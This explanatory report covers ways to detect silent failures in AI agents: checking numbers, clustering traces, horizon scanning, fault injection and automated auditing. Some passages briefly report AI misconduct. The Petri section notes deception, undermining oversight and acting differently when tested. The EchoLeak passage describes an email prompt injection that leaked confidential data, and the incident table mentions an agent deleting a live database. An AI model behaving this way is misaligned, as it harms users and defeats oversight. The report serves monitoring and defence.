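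An independent total can catch errors that a row count misses, such as a complete file that is a month out of date or contains wrong prices. If the shop's payment provider recorded sales of 48,750 for the same period, the reported figure is 34% too low, and the software can reject it even if the cause is unknown. Many tasks have no second source, however. A team could instead flag any total that is more than, say, 25% below the previous month's. This would catch the error here but miss a file that had lost 5% of its rows, and it would also flag a correct total from a month of poor sales.

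People who check an analysis by eye could easily miss the error too, because a total of 32,000 doesn't look wrong. *Vibe Analysis* (2026) reports how 18 data visualisation practitioners check work by language models. Eight look for visible errors, and only three compare the result with the raw data. One participant compares the smallest, largest and middle values with the source data, a quick test that could reveal missing rows.

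### Right number, wrong meaning

An agent can report a number that appears in its source but doesn't answer the question. In *NumTrace*, Zhu, White and colleagues (2026) asked agents how many shares of the games company Take-Two the investment group Point72 held at the end of 2022. GPT-6 Astra answered 256, which was in an official filing but was the holding of only one firm in the group. The whole group held 2,854,645 shares.

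Zhu and colleagues tested agents based on Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. For each numerical claim, they checked separately whether the digits and arithmetic matched the source and whether the number referred to the right organisation, quantity, period, unit and scope. The digits and arithmetic were right in 95% to 99% of the claims they could score. Of the claims that failed any check, 68% to 82% had the right number but referred to the wrong thing.

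Those shares depend partly on what Zhu and colleagues count as an error of meaning, which includes some cases of correct arithmetic on the wrong inputs. Without those cases, the range is 54% to 72%, still more than half. The test also relies on reference answers prepared in advance, which a team monitoring new questions would not have.

Software needs labels for the numbers to check their meaning without a reference answer. Companies that report to the US Securities and Exchange Commission attach machine-readable labels to many of their figures, giving the period, unit and accounting concept. FinVerify uses these labels where they exist. A language model identifies the inputs to each answer, and fixed rules then check dates, sources, whether the inputs are comparable, accounting relationships and financial definitions. FinVerify accepts an answer only if it satisfies every rule that applies,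 rejects it if it breaks a rule, and abstains if evidence is missing.

It did best on questions about subtotals in company accounts, where it could compare answers with filed values and formulas. It rejected 94 of 96 wrong numerical answers and accepted one, while also rejecting 17 correct answers. Longer financial analyses were harder:

| Decision on 357 analyses | FinVerify: wrong | FinVerify: correct | Reviewer model: wrong | Reviewer model: correct |
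|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 21 | 69 | 120 | 155 |
| Reject | 135 | 65 | 69 | 12 |
| Abstain | 34 | 33 | 1 | 0 |

FinVerify accepted far fewer wrong answers than the reviewer model, but it accepted only 69 of the 167 correct ones. A company that used it would have to send many correct analyses to a person for review. The comparison favours FinVerify, because the reviewer model could not read the filing tables, and Guan and colleagues had derived their five categories from the same 190 wrong answers.

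Checks of meaning can contain errors. When Zhu and colleagues reviewed their scoring software, they found 18 kinds of mistake, such as treating a refusal as a missing answer. Fixing these raised the share of Claude's claims that passed the check of meaning from 70.8% to 93.8%, although the answers had not changed. A team should therefore read a sample of rejected answers before concluding that the agent is at fault.

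### Conclusions in words and the choice of method

Many analyses end in a judgement. One agent in Guan and colleagues' sample reported that 43.3% of Apple's lease obligations fell due after more than five years, called this the majority, and concluded that the schedule "minimizes near-term liquidity ...". A programmer could write a rule to check that "majority" refers to more than half, but no simple rule can check the conclusion about liquidity.

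In *VeriGraph*, Jin, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to record the support for such statements as it works. The software automatically links each computed value to the data and code that produced it. The agent then attaches a statement, such as "revenue was $48,750", to a value, and derives further statements from earlier ones with a written reason. It can attach a statement only to a value that exists, so a reader can trace each conclusion back to the original table.

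To test the method, Jin and colleagues split answers into single claims and measured how many the recorded evidence supported. The share was 87.6% for their agent, compared with 78.5% for GPT-5.4, the best of the other agents. This share doesn't measure accuracy, because the agent could label a revenue figure "profit" and the software would accept the link. The record helps a reviewer find such a mistake by showing exactly where the agent attached the wrong description.

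A wrong choice of method can be harder to see, since every input may be real and every calculation correct. An agent was asked how significant one of Caterpillar's business segments was. It divided the segment's revenue by the company's total revenue and got 19.1%. The expected denominator was revenue from reportable segments, which the agent had also retrieved and which gives 17.5%. Rerunning the agent's calculation would not reveal the error, because it would use the same denominator and give 19.1% again.

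In *Do the Numbers Match the Plot?* (2026), a model writes a program to describe a dataset, and the system bases all later statistical statements on the program's output. This prevents the model from inventing a statistic in its text, but the program may still calculate the wrong one. FinVerify can catch a wrong method if the question or FinVerify's list of standard formulas contains a definition. Where analysts could reasonably disagree, for example about whether to report a mean or a median, there is no fixed answer to check against.

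### False source data

If the shop's own file records some sales twice, the agent can read every row and add them up correctly but still report the wrong revenue. The row count will match too. Dubey concludes that no check of the trace alone can detect a value that is wrong but plausible and well formed.

Only a comparison with an independent source, such as the payment provider's records, can reveal the error. A dashboard that draws on the same file would show the same inflated total.

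## Grouping many runs to find failures nobody was looking for

A wrong value that is plausible and well formed can pass every check of a single trace. Engineers can sometimes find it by comparing many traces, because the same small oddity appears in all of them.

*Taxi* (Dar, 2026) describes such a case from the company Rival. A faulty tool for finding patterns in text returned "no matches found" for searches that should have succeeded. The agents using it tried something else and often still completed the task. Anyone reading one of these runs would have seen an unsuccessful search, which is ordinary. Users noticed the fault only after software grouped the empty searches and they could see how many there were and how similar they looked.

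In another case, many runs each looked up the same unchanging fact about the company's infrastructure. None of them failed or wasted many steps, but together they wasted thousands. These are short anecdotes from a company about its own product, and Dar does not report how many groups revealed nothing useful.

People can also find recurring patterns by reading traces, though few teams could read 50,000 of them. Roig found four patterns in his 900 traces, including a tendency to guess how a database is organised instead of inspecting it.

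### How Clio groups conversations

Anthropic built a system called Clio to learn how people use its chatbot, including uses and harms that nobody had thought to test for. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe five steps:

1. **Extract attributes.** Code counts simple things, such as the number of turns in a conversation. A small language model answers set questions, such as what task the user wants done, in at most two sentences.
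2. **Embed.** Another model turns each answer into an *embedding*, a list of 768 numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar numbers.
3. **Cluster.** The k-means method starts with k centre points and assigns each embedding to the nearest one. It then moves each centre to the average of its members and repeats until the groups settle. Anthropic sometimes uses many thousands of clusters.
4. **Describe.** A larger model reads 50 summaries from the cluster and 50 similar ones from outside it, then writes a title and description that set the cluster apart.
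5. **Arrange.** A model sorts the clusters under broader headings, so that an analyst can start with a few dozen topics and work down.

An analyst can then colour the map of clusters by another attribute, such as the share of requests the chatbot refused, and look for clusters that stand out.

To protect privacy, the software discards clusters that contain too few conversations or too few different accounts. A model also removes any cluster whose description contains private information. In a test on 5,000 conversations, a model judged that about 10% of the originals could have identified a person or a small group. This fell to 1.5% for the summaries and to zero for the final descriptions.

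Tamkin and colleagues estimate that processing 100,000 conversations of 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) each costs $48.81. Agent traces can be a hundred times longer. At the same price per token, just reading 50,000 traces of 100,000 tokens each would cost $1,250.

### How accurate the clusters are

Anthropic's staff checked each step by hand, and the researchers also ran the system on artificial conversations whose topics they knew:

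| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Summaries that match the conversation (200 checked) | 96% |
| Accurate titles, clusters of ordinary conversations | 99% |
| Accurate titles, clusters of conversations flagged as harmful | 96% |
| Conversations that do not clearly belong in their cluster | 3% |
| Artificial conversations placed under the right topic, 20 ordinary topics | 94% |
| Artificial conversations placed under the right topic, 18 harmful topics | 84% |

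Clio's accuracy on the ordinary topics stayed above 92% in all 15 languages tested. But in both tests with artificial data, the researchers supplied the list of topics, and Clio only had to place its own clusters under them. Each topic also had about 1,000 conversations on average. The results show that Clio can sort common topics well, but not whether it would reveal a new problem that occurs in ten conversations.

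A topic is also easier to summarise than a mistake, because a model can identify a request for a revenue total even when it cannot determine whether the total was right.

### What Anthropic found with Clio

The clearest success was finding a network of automated accounts that used the chatbot to produce search-engine spam. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but Clio grouped the conversations into one large cluster, where staff could see many accounts asking for keywords on the same topic. Anthropic then removed the accounts.

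Anthropic also used Clio to look for unknown unknowns. In October 2024 it released a model that could operate a computer, and clustered conversations in which the model did so. Tamkin and colleagues report that the results helped improve safety measures, but they do not name a harm that the clusters revealed. Before the US elections that year, Anthropic clustered conversations about politics. Most of the activity it removed was ordinary campaigning, which its rules already prohibited. These cases show that clustering helps staff search a large amount of new activity, but they are weak evidence that it finds harms nobody had imagined.

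Clio was more informative about errors in Anthropic's existing *classifiers*, programs that flag harmful conversations. A model rated how concerning each of 500,000 conversations was, from 1 to 5. The researchers then compared each cluster's average rating with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The two measures mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71, so the clusters where they differed were worth examining.

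The classifiers had wrongly flagged advice on job applications and combat statistics for Dungeons & Dragons characters. They had often missed translations of sexually explicit text and had flagged only 31% of a cluster of unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes.

A team could test a reviewer model for agents in the same way, by looking for kinds of task where it raises surprisingly many or few alarms. However, the method needs a second judgment to compare with the reviewer's. Tamkin and colleagues treated their model's ratings as correct, so they would not have found a problem that both their model and the classifiers missed.

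### From conversations to agent traces

Anthropic uses a related method, *hierarchical summarization*, to monitor models that operate computers. A model summarises each interaction and then summarises the summaries. This can reveal fraud that is visible only in aggregate, such as a click farm, where each click is harmless by itself. The summarising model receives a list of possible harms, along with instructions to flag clearly harmful use that the list does not describe.

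In 2025 the AI research organisation Transluce released Docent, a tool for reviewing agent traces. Transluce's *Analysis Plans* suggests asking the same question about each trace, such as whether the agent tried to open files that do not exist, and then grouping the answers by cause. Its *Docent Agent* describes splitting the groups further until each is specific enough for a developer to act on. Docent can also turn up strange behaviour. *Analyzing long agent transcripts* reports that GPT-4o responded to repeated failure on one task by writing nonsense about "chestnut facts".

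Companies that sell such tools make larger claims. In TWIML AI's *How to Find the Agent Failures Your Evals Miss with Scott Clark* (2026), Clark, who heads Distributional, describes tool-use hallucinations that standard tests miss. He recommends clustering numerical "fingerprints" of traces to find unanticipated failures.

Several methods need to know which runs failed. *From Noisy Traces to Root Causes* (2026) groups failed traces by their errors. When a component fails silently, the method instead uses the task's outcome and the path the agent took. In ordinary use, however, teams rarely know the outcome.

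Even when the outcome of each run is known, a pattern that is common in failed runs may not identify them, because it may also be common in successful runs. In *Gym-Anything* (2026), a model read batches of run summaries and named recurring patterns. In one pattern, the agent gave up on a program's graphical interface and switched to the command line or another tool. This happened in 38% of failed runs and 19% of successful ones. If 2% of all runs failed, only about 4% of the runs with this pattern would be failures. *PEARL* (2026), a method for training agents, deals with this by discarding a cluster of failures if its centre falls inside a cluster of successful behaviour.

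### Testing a pattern on every trace

A pattern that someone notices in 20 traces may not hold in thousands of others. *Insights Generator* (Manglik, Kalmath and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Scale AI in which some agents read a sample of traces and propose explanations. Other agents then test each explanation on all the traces and label it confirmed, refuted or inconclusive.

The system examined 112 runs in which an agent used Python on a set of difficult academic questions and answered wrongly. In 94 of them, the code ran without errors but used the wrong mathematical model. In 19 runs, the agent cross-checked its work but missed the mistake because it checked only whether the calculation was internally consistent. The system had the answer key showing which runs were wrong, so this finding is more useful for explaining silent failures than for detecting them.

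To test whether such reports are useful, Manglik and colleagues asked 12 software engineers to improve an agent that edits spreadsheets. Six engineers received a report from the researchers' system, and six received one from a simpler system. The agent originally solved 27.0% of the test tasks. After the engineers' changes, it solved an average of 57.4% in the group with the researchers' report and 43.2% in the other group.

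On a harder set of professional tasks, the scores were 18.4% and 20.5%, compared with 19.4% for the unmodified agent, so neither report made much difference. Experts who rated the individual findings on the spreadsheet tasks also scored the two systems almost equally. Everyone in a group received the same report, so the study compares only two reports per task set and is weaker evidence about the systems in general. A report cost about $44 on the two smaller datasets and $174 on the longer traces.

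### A worked example: 50,000 runs and some round totals

Suppose a company's agent answers questions about customers' sales files and completes 50,000 runs in a month. For each run, software records the kind of file, the tools called and the total reported, and a model writes a one-sentence summary. The team sorts the runs into 400 clusters and compares them on each attribute. One cluster contains questions about spreadsheet workbooks, and most of its totals are multiples of 1,000:

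| | Runs | Round totals | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workbook cluster | 120 | 84 | 70% |
| All other runs | 49,880 | 499 | 1% |

Nobody would question a single total of 52,000, but at the usual rate of 1%, the cluster would contain only one or two round totals. Some clusters will always look odd by chance. If the team compares 400 clusters on 30 attributes, it makes 12,000 comparisons, and about 12 should show a deviation with a one-in-a-thousand probability. A jump from 1% to 70% is far too large to be due to chance.

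The cluster is only a lead, since these customers might keep their accounts in thousands. An analyst opens the original workbooks for 20 of the 84 runs and finds that 17 totals are wrong. In all 17, a sheet of sales targets comes before the sheet of actual sales. The file-reading tool returned only the first sheet, and the agent added up the targets and reported the total as revenue. Companies usually set round targets, so the sums were round too. As with the half-read sales file, neither tracing nor recomputation would have caught the error.

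A group of apparent failures may also mean that the reference answers are wrong. Dar compared four models' judgments of 2,737 warnings about possible security flaws in code. All four disagreed with the reference answer on 574 warnings, whereas independent errors would have produced about 120 such cases. Almost half of the 574 came from a single code collection, where the models' verdicts looked reasonable and the reference answers may be wrong.

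Next, the team tests its explanation on all 50,000 runs. A script finds 310 runs in which the workbook had several sheets and the tool read only one. The team compares the answers from these runs with the sales sheets and finds that 205 are wrong. Only 71 of the 205 were in the original cluster. The others were grouped elsewhere because their summaries were about bonuses or regional performance.

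To confirm the cause, the team makes a workbook with a known sales total and runs the agent on it ten times with the targets first and ten times with the sales first. If nine runs fail with the targets first and none fail with the sales first, the order of the sheets is very probably the cause. *ProbeAgent* (2026) automates a similar step by creating new tasks that keep the suspected condition but change the surroundings, then checking whether the same agent repeats the mistake.

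The workbook then becomes a test for every new version of the agent, and the team adds an alert for runs in which the tool reads only one of several sheets. To check such an alert, an engineer using Rival's software can list runs known to have failed, and the software reports an error if the alert does not flag them. The software also reports "skip" instead of "pass" when no run met the alert's conditions, because an alert with a misspelled tool name could otherwise report "pass" for months.

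### The attributes decide what can be seen

The round totals stood out because the team had recorded totals and file types. If it had grouped runs only by question topic, the 205 wrong answers would have been scattered among thousands of correct ones.

Dar grouped the steps from the security experiment in two ways. Grouping them by the subject of the code showed that all four models were right only about a quarter of the time on network security, but almost 90% of the time on code that was third-party or not in live use. Grouping them by what the agents did would have separated right from wrong verdicts less clearly, because models that disagreed about a warning had investigated it almost as similarly as models that agreed. In one case, Claude and DeepSeek read the same three files in the same order, but one reported a vulnerability and the other a false alarm.

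Clusters can also become outdated. Rival's software can assign new runs to existing clusters, which saves work. But if it picks the cluster with the nearest centre, even a new kind of failure goes into an old cluster under an old title. The team has to rebuild the clusters from time to time to find such failures.

### Errors in the summaries

If 4% of summaries are inaccurate, as in Anthropic's check, 50,000 runs will produce about 2,000 inaccurate summaries, almost ten times the number of wrong totals in the example. Summaries of agent traces may be inaccurate more often, because the most common error in that check was leaving out part of a long conversation.

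A summary can also be accurate and still hide the failure. For example, "The agent calculated total revenue from a workbook" fairly describes what the agent appeared to do in all 205 runs. Measurements taken by code, such as the number of sheets read, avoid this problem. Analysts also need to read the original traces before they act. Anthropic does not automatically ban accounts based on a cluster.

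### Rare failures and privacy

A failure that occurs once or twice does not form a cluster. By default, *PEARL* requires at least ten similar cases to form one and leaves isolated cases ungrouped. A team could read the ungrouped cases, but there may be thousands of them.

K-means assigns every run to a cluster, so it puts a rare failure into whichever large cluster is nearest. If two strange runs end up in a cluster of 1,000 and a model names the cluster from a random sample of 50, the model has about a 10% chance of reading at least one of them. Clio also instructs the model to choose a name that fits most of the sample, not one or two cases.

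The results of *ProbeAgent* suggest that this could miss many kinds of failure. It produced 536 descriptions of how agents fail from 1,244 failures, or just over two failures per description on average. Some descriptions may be narrower than they need to be, but many kinds of failure could still be too rare to form a cluster of ten.

Privacy rules make rare failures even harder to find. A rule that discards clusters drawn from too few accounts can also hide a frequent failure if it affects only one customer. If an agent misreads that customer's files 40 times, all 40 runs belong to one account, and the software discards the cluster. A company with eight business customers could not use a minimum of ten accounts, because no cluster would reach it.

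Clio's instructions also tell the model to leave proper nouns out of its summaries. If an agent fails only on files from one supplier, the summary omits the best clue, which is the supplier's name. A team could instead replace each name with a code that only a few people can look up. Runs involving "supplier 17" could then still form a group.

Anthropic resolves the conflict by running Clio for safety work without minimum cluster sizes or the privacy audit of clusters. This version can link results to individual accounts, but only a small number of authorised staff may see the results. Anthropic also keeps the number of clusters secret, because an attacker could use it to estimate how much coordinated activity would go unnoticed.

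Even without the minimum sizes, Clio is not a good way to find single cases. Tamkin and colleagues say it is not useful for rare behaviour, such as one example of extreme misuse, and cannot prove that a problem is absent.

### Discovery after the harm

Clustering needs several examples of a failure, so some users have already received wrong answers by the time anyone finds it. In the worked example, 205 users had. Rarer failures take longer to find. If a failure occurs in one run in 5,000 and the agent completes 50,000 runs a month, collecting ten examples takes about a month.

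A team that clusters runs every day instead of every month finds common failures sooner, but each day's runs contain fewer examples of rare ones. The team can include runs from earlier weeks to accumulate examples, but it still has to wait for enough of them to occur.

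## Horizon scanning and stress tests before deployment

Before release, a team has no users and few traces to group. It can still look for possible failures by searching outside sources for changes and failures that may affect its agent (horizon scanning), or by provoking failures in a test environment (stress testing).

### How a horizon scan works

In 1975 the management scholar Igor Ansoff introduced the idea of *weak signals*, early and vague information about a change whose form and effects nobody can yet describe. He argued that a firm should start with small preparations and do more as the information improves, because if it waits for precise information it may have no time left to act.

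Horizon scanners first choose their sources. Spain's RedETS programme, which looks for new non-drug health technologies, identified 338 between 2016 and 2023. Its main sources were the research database PubMed (23.6%), the biomedical press (22.2%) and industry (20.3%), as Puñal-Riobóo, López-Loureiro and colleagues (2025) report in *PD155 RedETS Horizon Scanning*. A scan limited to one of these sources would probably have missed most of the technologies.

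Horizon scanning soon turns up more than anyone can study in depth, so scanners filter what they collect. *PD156 Scanning The Right Horizons* (Ng, Ju and colleagues, 2025) reports that Singapore's scanners identified 1,703 medical technologies in four years. The ecologists who run a yearly scan for conservation look for issues that are new and specific and have a realistic chance of becoming important. *Conservation issues on the horizon* (Applied Ecologists Blog, 2019) gives the example of invasive lionfish colonising the Atlantic. Vague issues are hard to respond to, and many people have usually heard of them already.

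Experts then judge the remaining issues, often with a version of the *Delphi method*. Each expert scores every issue anonymously, reads the others' reasoning and scores again. For *A transatlantic perspective on 20 emerging issues in biological engineering*, 27 participants each submitted two to five issues, and the group narrowed these 54 to 135 submissions to 20. This works only if the issues are similarly specific, because a broad one such as "regulation of bioengineering" includes many narrower ones and tends to score higher than any of them.

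Finally, the scanners give their results to someone who can act on them. In England, the Innovation Observatory sends briefings to the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which decides whether to recommend new treatments. The observatory times these briefings so that the decision can coincide with regulatory approval (Khan, Gonzalez-Moral and colleagues, 2023, *Closing the loop between horizon scanning and health technology assessment*).

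### How often scans find what later matters

*Ten Years On* (Sutherland, Fleishman and colleagues, 2019) reviews the 15 issues identified in 2009 by the first of ten yearly conservation scans. It reports that five issues, including microplastic pollution and synthetic meat, had widespread effects, six had moderate effects, one had little effect and three had not emerged. If issues with widespread or moderate effects count as correct detections, the scan's precision was 11 in 15, or 73%. However, the scanners were assessing their own work, and the review gives no estimate of recall because it covers only issues on the 2009 list.

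*Assessing the accuracy of forecasting* (2004) comes closer to measuring recall. It treats the predictions of the UK's National Horizon Scanning Centre like the results of a diagnostic test and compares them with expert opinion three to five years later. The centre had correctly predicted 71% of the technologies that experts then judged to have had an impact. But the comparison includes only technologies that the centre had made predictions about, so one it never noticed would not lower the figure.

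In a preliminary analysis of technologies from the Spanish programme's main sources, 31% had received a full official assessment, and the scanners had identified all of these three years earlier. Some of this success may be circular, because agencies may use the scans to choose what to assess.

These figures are weak evidence of how well a scan would work for agents, because a conservation threat may take a decade to develop, whereas a data supplier can change a file format overnight. *Reporting Horizon Scanning Studies* points out that scanners have no standard way to report how they identify, select and rank topics. This makes it hard to learn why one scan did better than another.

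### A scan for a data-analysis agent

Suppose a company is about to release an agent that answers questions about customers' sales files. Its team could turn signals from five sources into tests and alerts:

| Source | Signal | Possible failure | Test or alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data supplier's notices | Long files will soon arrive in pages | The agent adds up only the first page | Alert if the number of rows read differs from the supplier's count |
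| Research on agents | An agent replaced a missing company with one of a similar name | The agent reports another customer's sales | Test with a customer who is not in the data |
| Incident records | A coding agent deleted a live database | The agent changes a customer's file | Alert on any attempt to write to a source file |
| The company's accountants | One customer sometimes reports in thousands | The total is wrong by a factor of 1,000 | Alert if a total is 100 times larger or smaller than last month's |
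| Model provider's notices | The provider will retire the current model | Anomaly thresholds no longer work | Repeat all tests and refit the detector on the new model |

The people who judge these signals should include some who know the data and some who know the software. For example, an accountant, two engineers, a support worker and a security specialist might score each signal's importance from 0 to 10. In the first round, they score the customer's reporting in thousands at 2, 3, 3, 4 and 9, a median of 3. The accountant, who gave the 9, adds an anonymous note that the customer switched units twice last year without warning. In the second round, the scores are 6, 7, 7, 8 and 9, and the median rises to 7. If the group had simply voted in the first round, it would have dropped the issue, because only the accountant knew why it mattered.

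The team then gives each test or alert an owner and a deadline before release. An entry such as "the agent may report wrong totals" would get high scores from everyone but would be too vague for an engineer to turn into a test or alert.

### What incident records leave out

Public records of earlier failures are useful because they show what has gone wrong elsewhere. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) contains 487 records of agent-related events disclosed since 2022. A generative AI agent acted in 336 of them, and 81 of those (24%) involved actual harm. The researchers warn that this share reflects how they assembled the collection and does not measure the risk of using agents. Many records come from research demonstrations or responsible disclosures of security flaws, which rarely involve harm.

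Other databases rely on news articles or voluntary reports. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, point out that these may favour incidents that attract public attention over those that are most likely or most severe. The deletion of Lemkin's database became news because he noticed it and posted screenshots. If an agent adds up only half of a sales file and nobody notices, nobody can report it. A team that ranked its tests by the number of public incidents would give too little attention to silent failures.

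Even a reported incident may lack the detail needed to design a test. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) divides causes into system factors, such as training and the software around the model; contextual factors, such as tools and the information they return; and cognitive errors, such as overlooking or misinterpreting an input. ("Cognitive" here describes behaviour, without assuming that an agent thinks like a person.) In the case of the half-read sales file, the tool returned only part of the file (a contextual factor), the surrounding software did not mark the gap (a system factor), and the agent overlooked it (a cognitive error). A team could respond to each cause with a different change.

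Investigators need the agent's activity logs, documentation of the system and details of its tools to identify such causes. The news-based databases contain none of these. Ezell and colleagues illustrate the problem with EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers reported in 2025. An email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal confidential data. It is unclear from the public account whether the model mistook the instructions for a user's request or recognised them as malicious and followed them anyway, and these two errors call for different tests.

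The logs may also be deleted before anyone asks for them. Ezell and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and longer for violations of its rules. A company that discovers a wrong total in its yearly audit may therefore have to rely on its own records.

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) stresses that collecting incidents alone does not reduce risk. Someone has to work out which causes could also occur in another system. Ezell and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that could fail to fix a bug because it does not receive all the error messages. A team building a sales agent might skip this example because it concerns programming, although the half-read file failure has the same cause.

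### Generating scenarios systematically

Teams can also construct possible failures that no record contains. Ziosi and colleagues describe several methods from older safety engineering. In a *hazard and operability study*, engineers list the quantities in a process and combine each with guidewords such as "no", "less" and "more". They then ask what could cause each deviation and what would follow. For the sales agent, part of the result could be:

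| Quantity | None | Fewer than expected | More than expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rows returned | The agent reports sales of zero | The agent adds up half of the file | The agent counts some sales twice |
| Sheets read | The agent invents a total | The agent misses the sheet of actual sales | The agent adds sales targets to sales |
| Customers matched | The agent uses a similar name | The agent leaves out one of the customer's accounts | The agent combines two customers |

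An engineer could fill in the cell for the half-read file without ever having heard of such a failure. The method still requires imagination, because someone has to choose the quantities. This table would miss a complete file that is a month out of date unless the engineer also listed the age of the data. Ziosi and colleagues add that such methods suit bounded, predictable systems but can struggle with general-purpose models, whose parts interact in complex ways.

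A language model can produce many more scenarios. La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues (2026), in *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills*, took 2,078 computer-based tasks from a US government database of occupations. They gave GPT-4o-mini a description of how agents, goals, surroundings and workers can interact, and asked it for up to five risks per task. The model produced 8,356 scenarios covering 209 job roles.

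Forty-five workers each rated ten scenarios from their own occupation, giving an average of 4.03 out of 5 for plausibility and 2.96 for originality. A second language model rated all the scenarios and gave 4.81 for plausibility and 1.80 for originality. La Malfa and colleagues take these ratings as a sign that the scenarios are realistic, but low originality is a drawback for a team looking for unanticipated failures. The researchers had also limited the number of scenarios per task, partly to avoid highly speculative cases.

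The largest category was erroneous actions by agents, with 30.6% of scenarios, followed by the erosion of workers' skills and oversight, with 21.3%. Only 57 scenarios, or 0.7%, were about fabrication. La Malfa and colleagues warn that these shares describe their collection, not how often the risks occur. A team that allocated its testing time in proportion to these shares would hardly test for fabrication, even though it was common in RetryRealistic when tools broke.

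To build a classification of risks, La Malfa and colleagues combined the 8,356 scenarios the model had generated with 222 workplace incidents and 11 failures from a separate experiment with agents. One of the 15 resulting categories, geopolitical and security risks, came entirely from the real cases. The generated scenarios may have omitted it partly because the model produced them for one job task at a time. The real cases could reveal this gap only because someone had noticed and recorded them.

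### Scenarios with a price

A team with a long list of scenarios still has to decide which ones to prepare for. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) propose that one group write detailed accounts of possible AI catastrophes and that a second group, made up of insurance underwriters, estimate their probability and cost. Decision-makers would receive a summary, and the groups would repeat the process.

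US insurers already do something similar for terrorism. One official exercise describes a car bomb at a named street corner in Atlanta, including the amount of radioactive caesium, the wind and the area affected, and insurers have to estimate their losses. These details let a company count the insured buildings in that area, which it couldn't do if asked only about "a terrorist attack".

Carpenter and colleagues start from a standard insurance formula for the total loss over a period t:

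X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

N(t) is the number of harmful events in the period, and each Z is the cost of one event. If the team with the sales agent expects an unannounced change of units once every two years, at $20,000 each time, its expected loss from this cause is $10,000 a year. A failure that nobody has imagined adds nothing to the estimate, however much it would cost.

The proposal divides events into those that nobody has imagined, those that have been imagined but have not occurred, and those that have occurred. Each new scenario moves an event from the first group to the second. In the researchers' mathematical model, and under their assumptions about costs, the process gives better estimates than relying on past events alone. The model also supports keeping the writers and underwriters independent. But the process cannot count the events that are still unimagined, and Carpenter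 and colleagues acknowledge that this uncertainty remains. Their support for the process is theoretical, and they are concerned with catastrophes rather than smaller errors such as wrong sales totals.

### Fault injection as a search

A scenario records what people expect an agent to do. In fault injection, engineers choose the fault but do not have to predict the agent's response, so the test can reveal behavior they did not expect. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) adds that many faults are too rare, dangerous or dependent on timing to wait for in real use.

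Engineers can inject faults at several points. AgentChaos changes the language model's responses, while MAS-FIRE's broader classification of faults includes faulty messages between agents. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) describes a tool that can interfere with model calls, tool calls and messages between agents. It saves matching traces of runs with and without the fault, but people still have to compare them. One pair of runs is not enough, because agents' behavior varies between runs even without a fault.

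*ReliabilityBench* (2026) measures reliability as R(k, ε, λ), where k stands for repeated attempts at a task, ε for changes to how the task is presented and λ for faults injected into the tools. The tasks involve scheduling, travel booking, customer support and online shopping. Software checks the final state of each system instead of the agent's wording.

The benchmark's developers found that success on a single attempt overstated reliability by 20% to 40%. An agent that succeeds on 90% of independent attempts will succeed three times in a row only 73% of the time. Tool faults reduced performance more steeply than changes to the task did, and simpler agent designs coped better with stress than complex ones. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) notes that the benchmark covers only two models and short tasks, so these findings may not hold widely.

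The changes to the task are an example of *metamorphic testing*, in which engineers alter an input in a way that should have a known effect on the result. This can reveal an error even if they do not know the right answer or what might go wrong. For example, shuffling the rows of a sales file should not change the total. If a tool always returns only the first half of the file, the agent may report 32,000 for the original order and 23,100 after a shuffle, so at least one total must be wrong. The test would not reveal duplicate sales records, because they add the same amount in any order.

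No team can tell what share of an agent's possible behaviour such tests have covered. *FLARE* (2026), a paper on a tool that searches for failures in multi-agent systems, states that no known work formally describes the range of behaviour of these systems, or even of a single language model. It also notes that descriptions of what an agent should do are often scattered across prompts, comments and configuration files, so a tester may not know whether an odd result is a failure.

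### Automated auditing

Petri, an auditing tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, uses one model to search for bad behaviour in another. It starts from *seed instructions*, short descriptions in ordinary language of what to investigate. An auditor model then invents a setting, simulates the tools and holds a multi-turn conversation with the model under test. According to Anthropic, a judge model scores each transcript on several measures so that people can read the most worrying ones first. A later version, Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, comes with more than 170 seeds.

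Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) describes a trial with 111 seeds and 14 models. It elicited deception, attempts to undermine oversight, whistleblowing and cooperation with harmful requests. The trial shows that automated search can elicit such behaviour in many simulated settings, but not how often it occurs in ordinary use. Anthropic has since used Petri to assess every Claude model from Sonnet 4.5 onwards.

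The search is more open than a fixed test because the auditor can respond to what the model being tested does. It still depends on what people anticipated, since they write the seeds and choose what the judge scores. A strange behaviour that scores low on every measure may never reach a human reader. Petri's measures mainly cover misconduct, so a team looking for wrong sales totals would have to write its own seeds. It would do better to use real files with known answers, because an auditor that simulates a file may get the total wrong itself.

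Models may behave differently if they recognise that they are being tested, so Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) tries to make the settings more realistic. It also adds 70 scenarios.

### Does scanning help with failures that nobody listed?

One objection to all these methods is that people can list, inject or ask about only the failures they can imagine. Supporters of scanning can reply that practice in thinking about failures helps a team recognise unlisted ones sooner. For instance, a team that has discussed half-read files might be quicker to suspect that an agent has skipped a sheet in a workbook.

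There is little evidence that horizon scanning helps people recognise unlisted failures faster. Sutherland and colleagues found that 12 conservation organisations had become more aware of, and more involved in, most of the issues from the 2009 scan. But the review had no comparison group, and awareness of microplastics would probably have grown without the scan. The Spanish scanners identified technologies three years before their official assessment, which shows that a scan can give early notice of the items it lists. Neither study measured how quickly people recognised something that was *not* on a list. Researchers could test this by having one of two groups carry out a scan, then giving both groups the same traces containing an unfamiliar failure and comparing how long each takes to find it.

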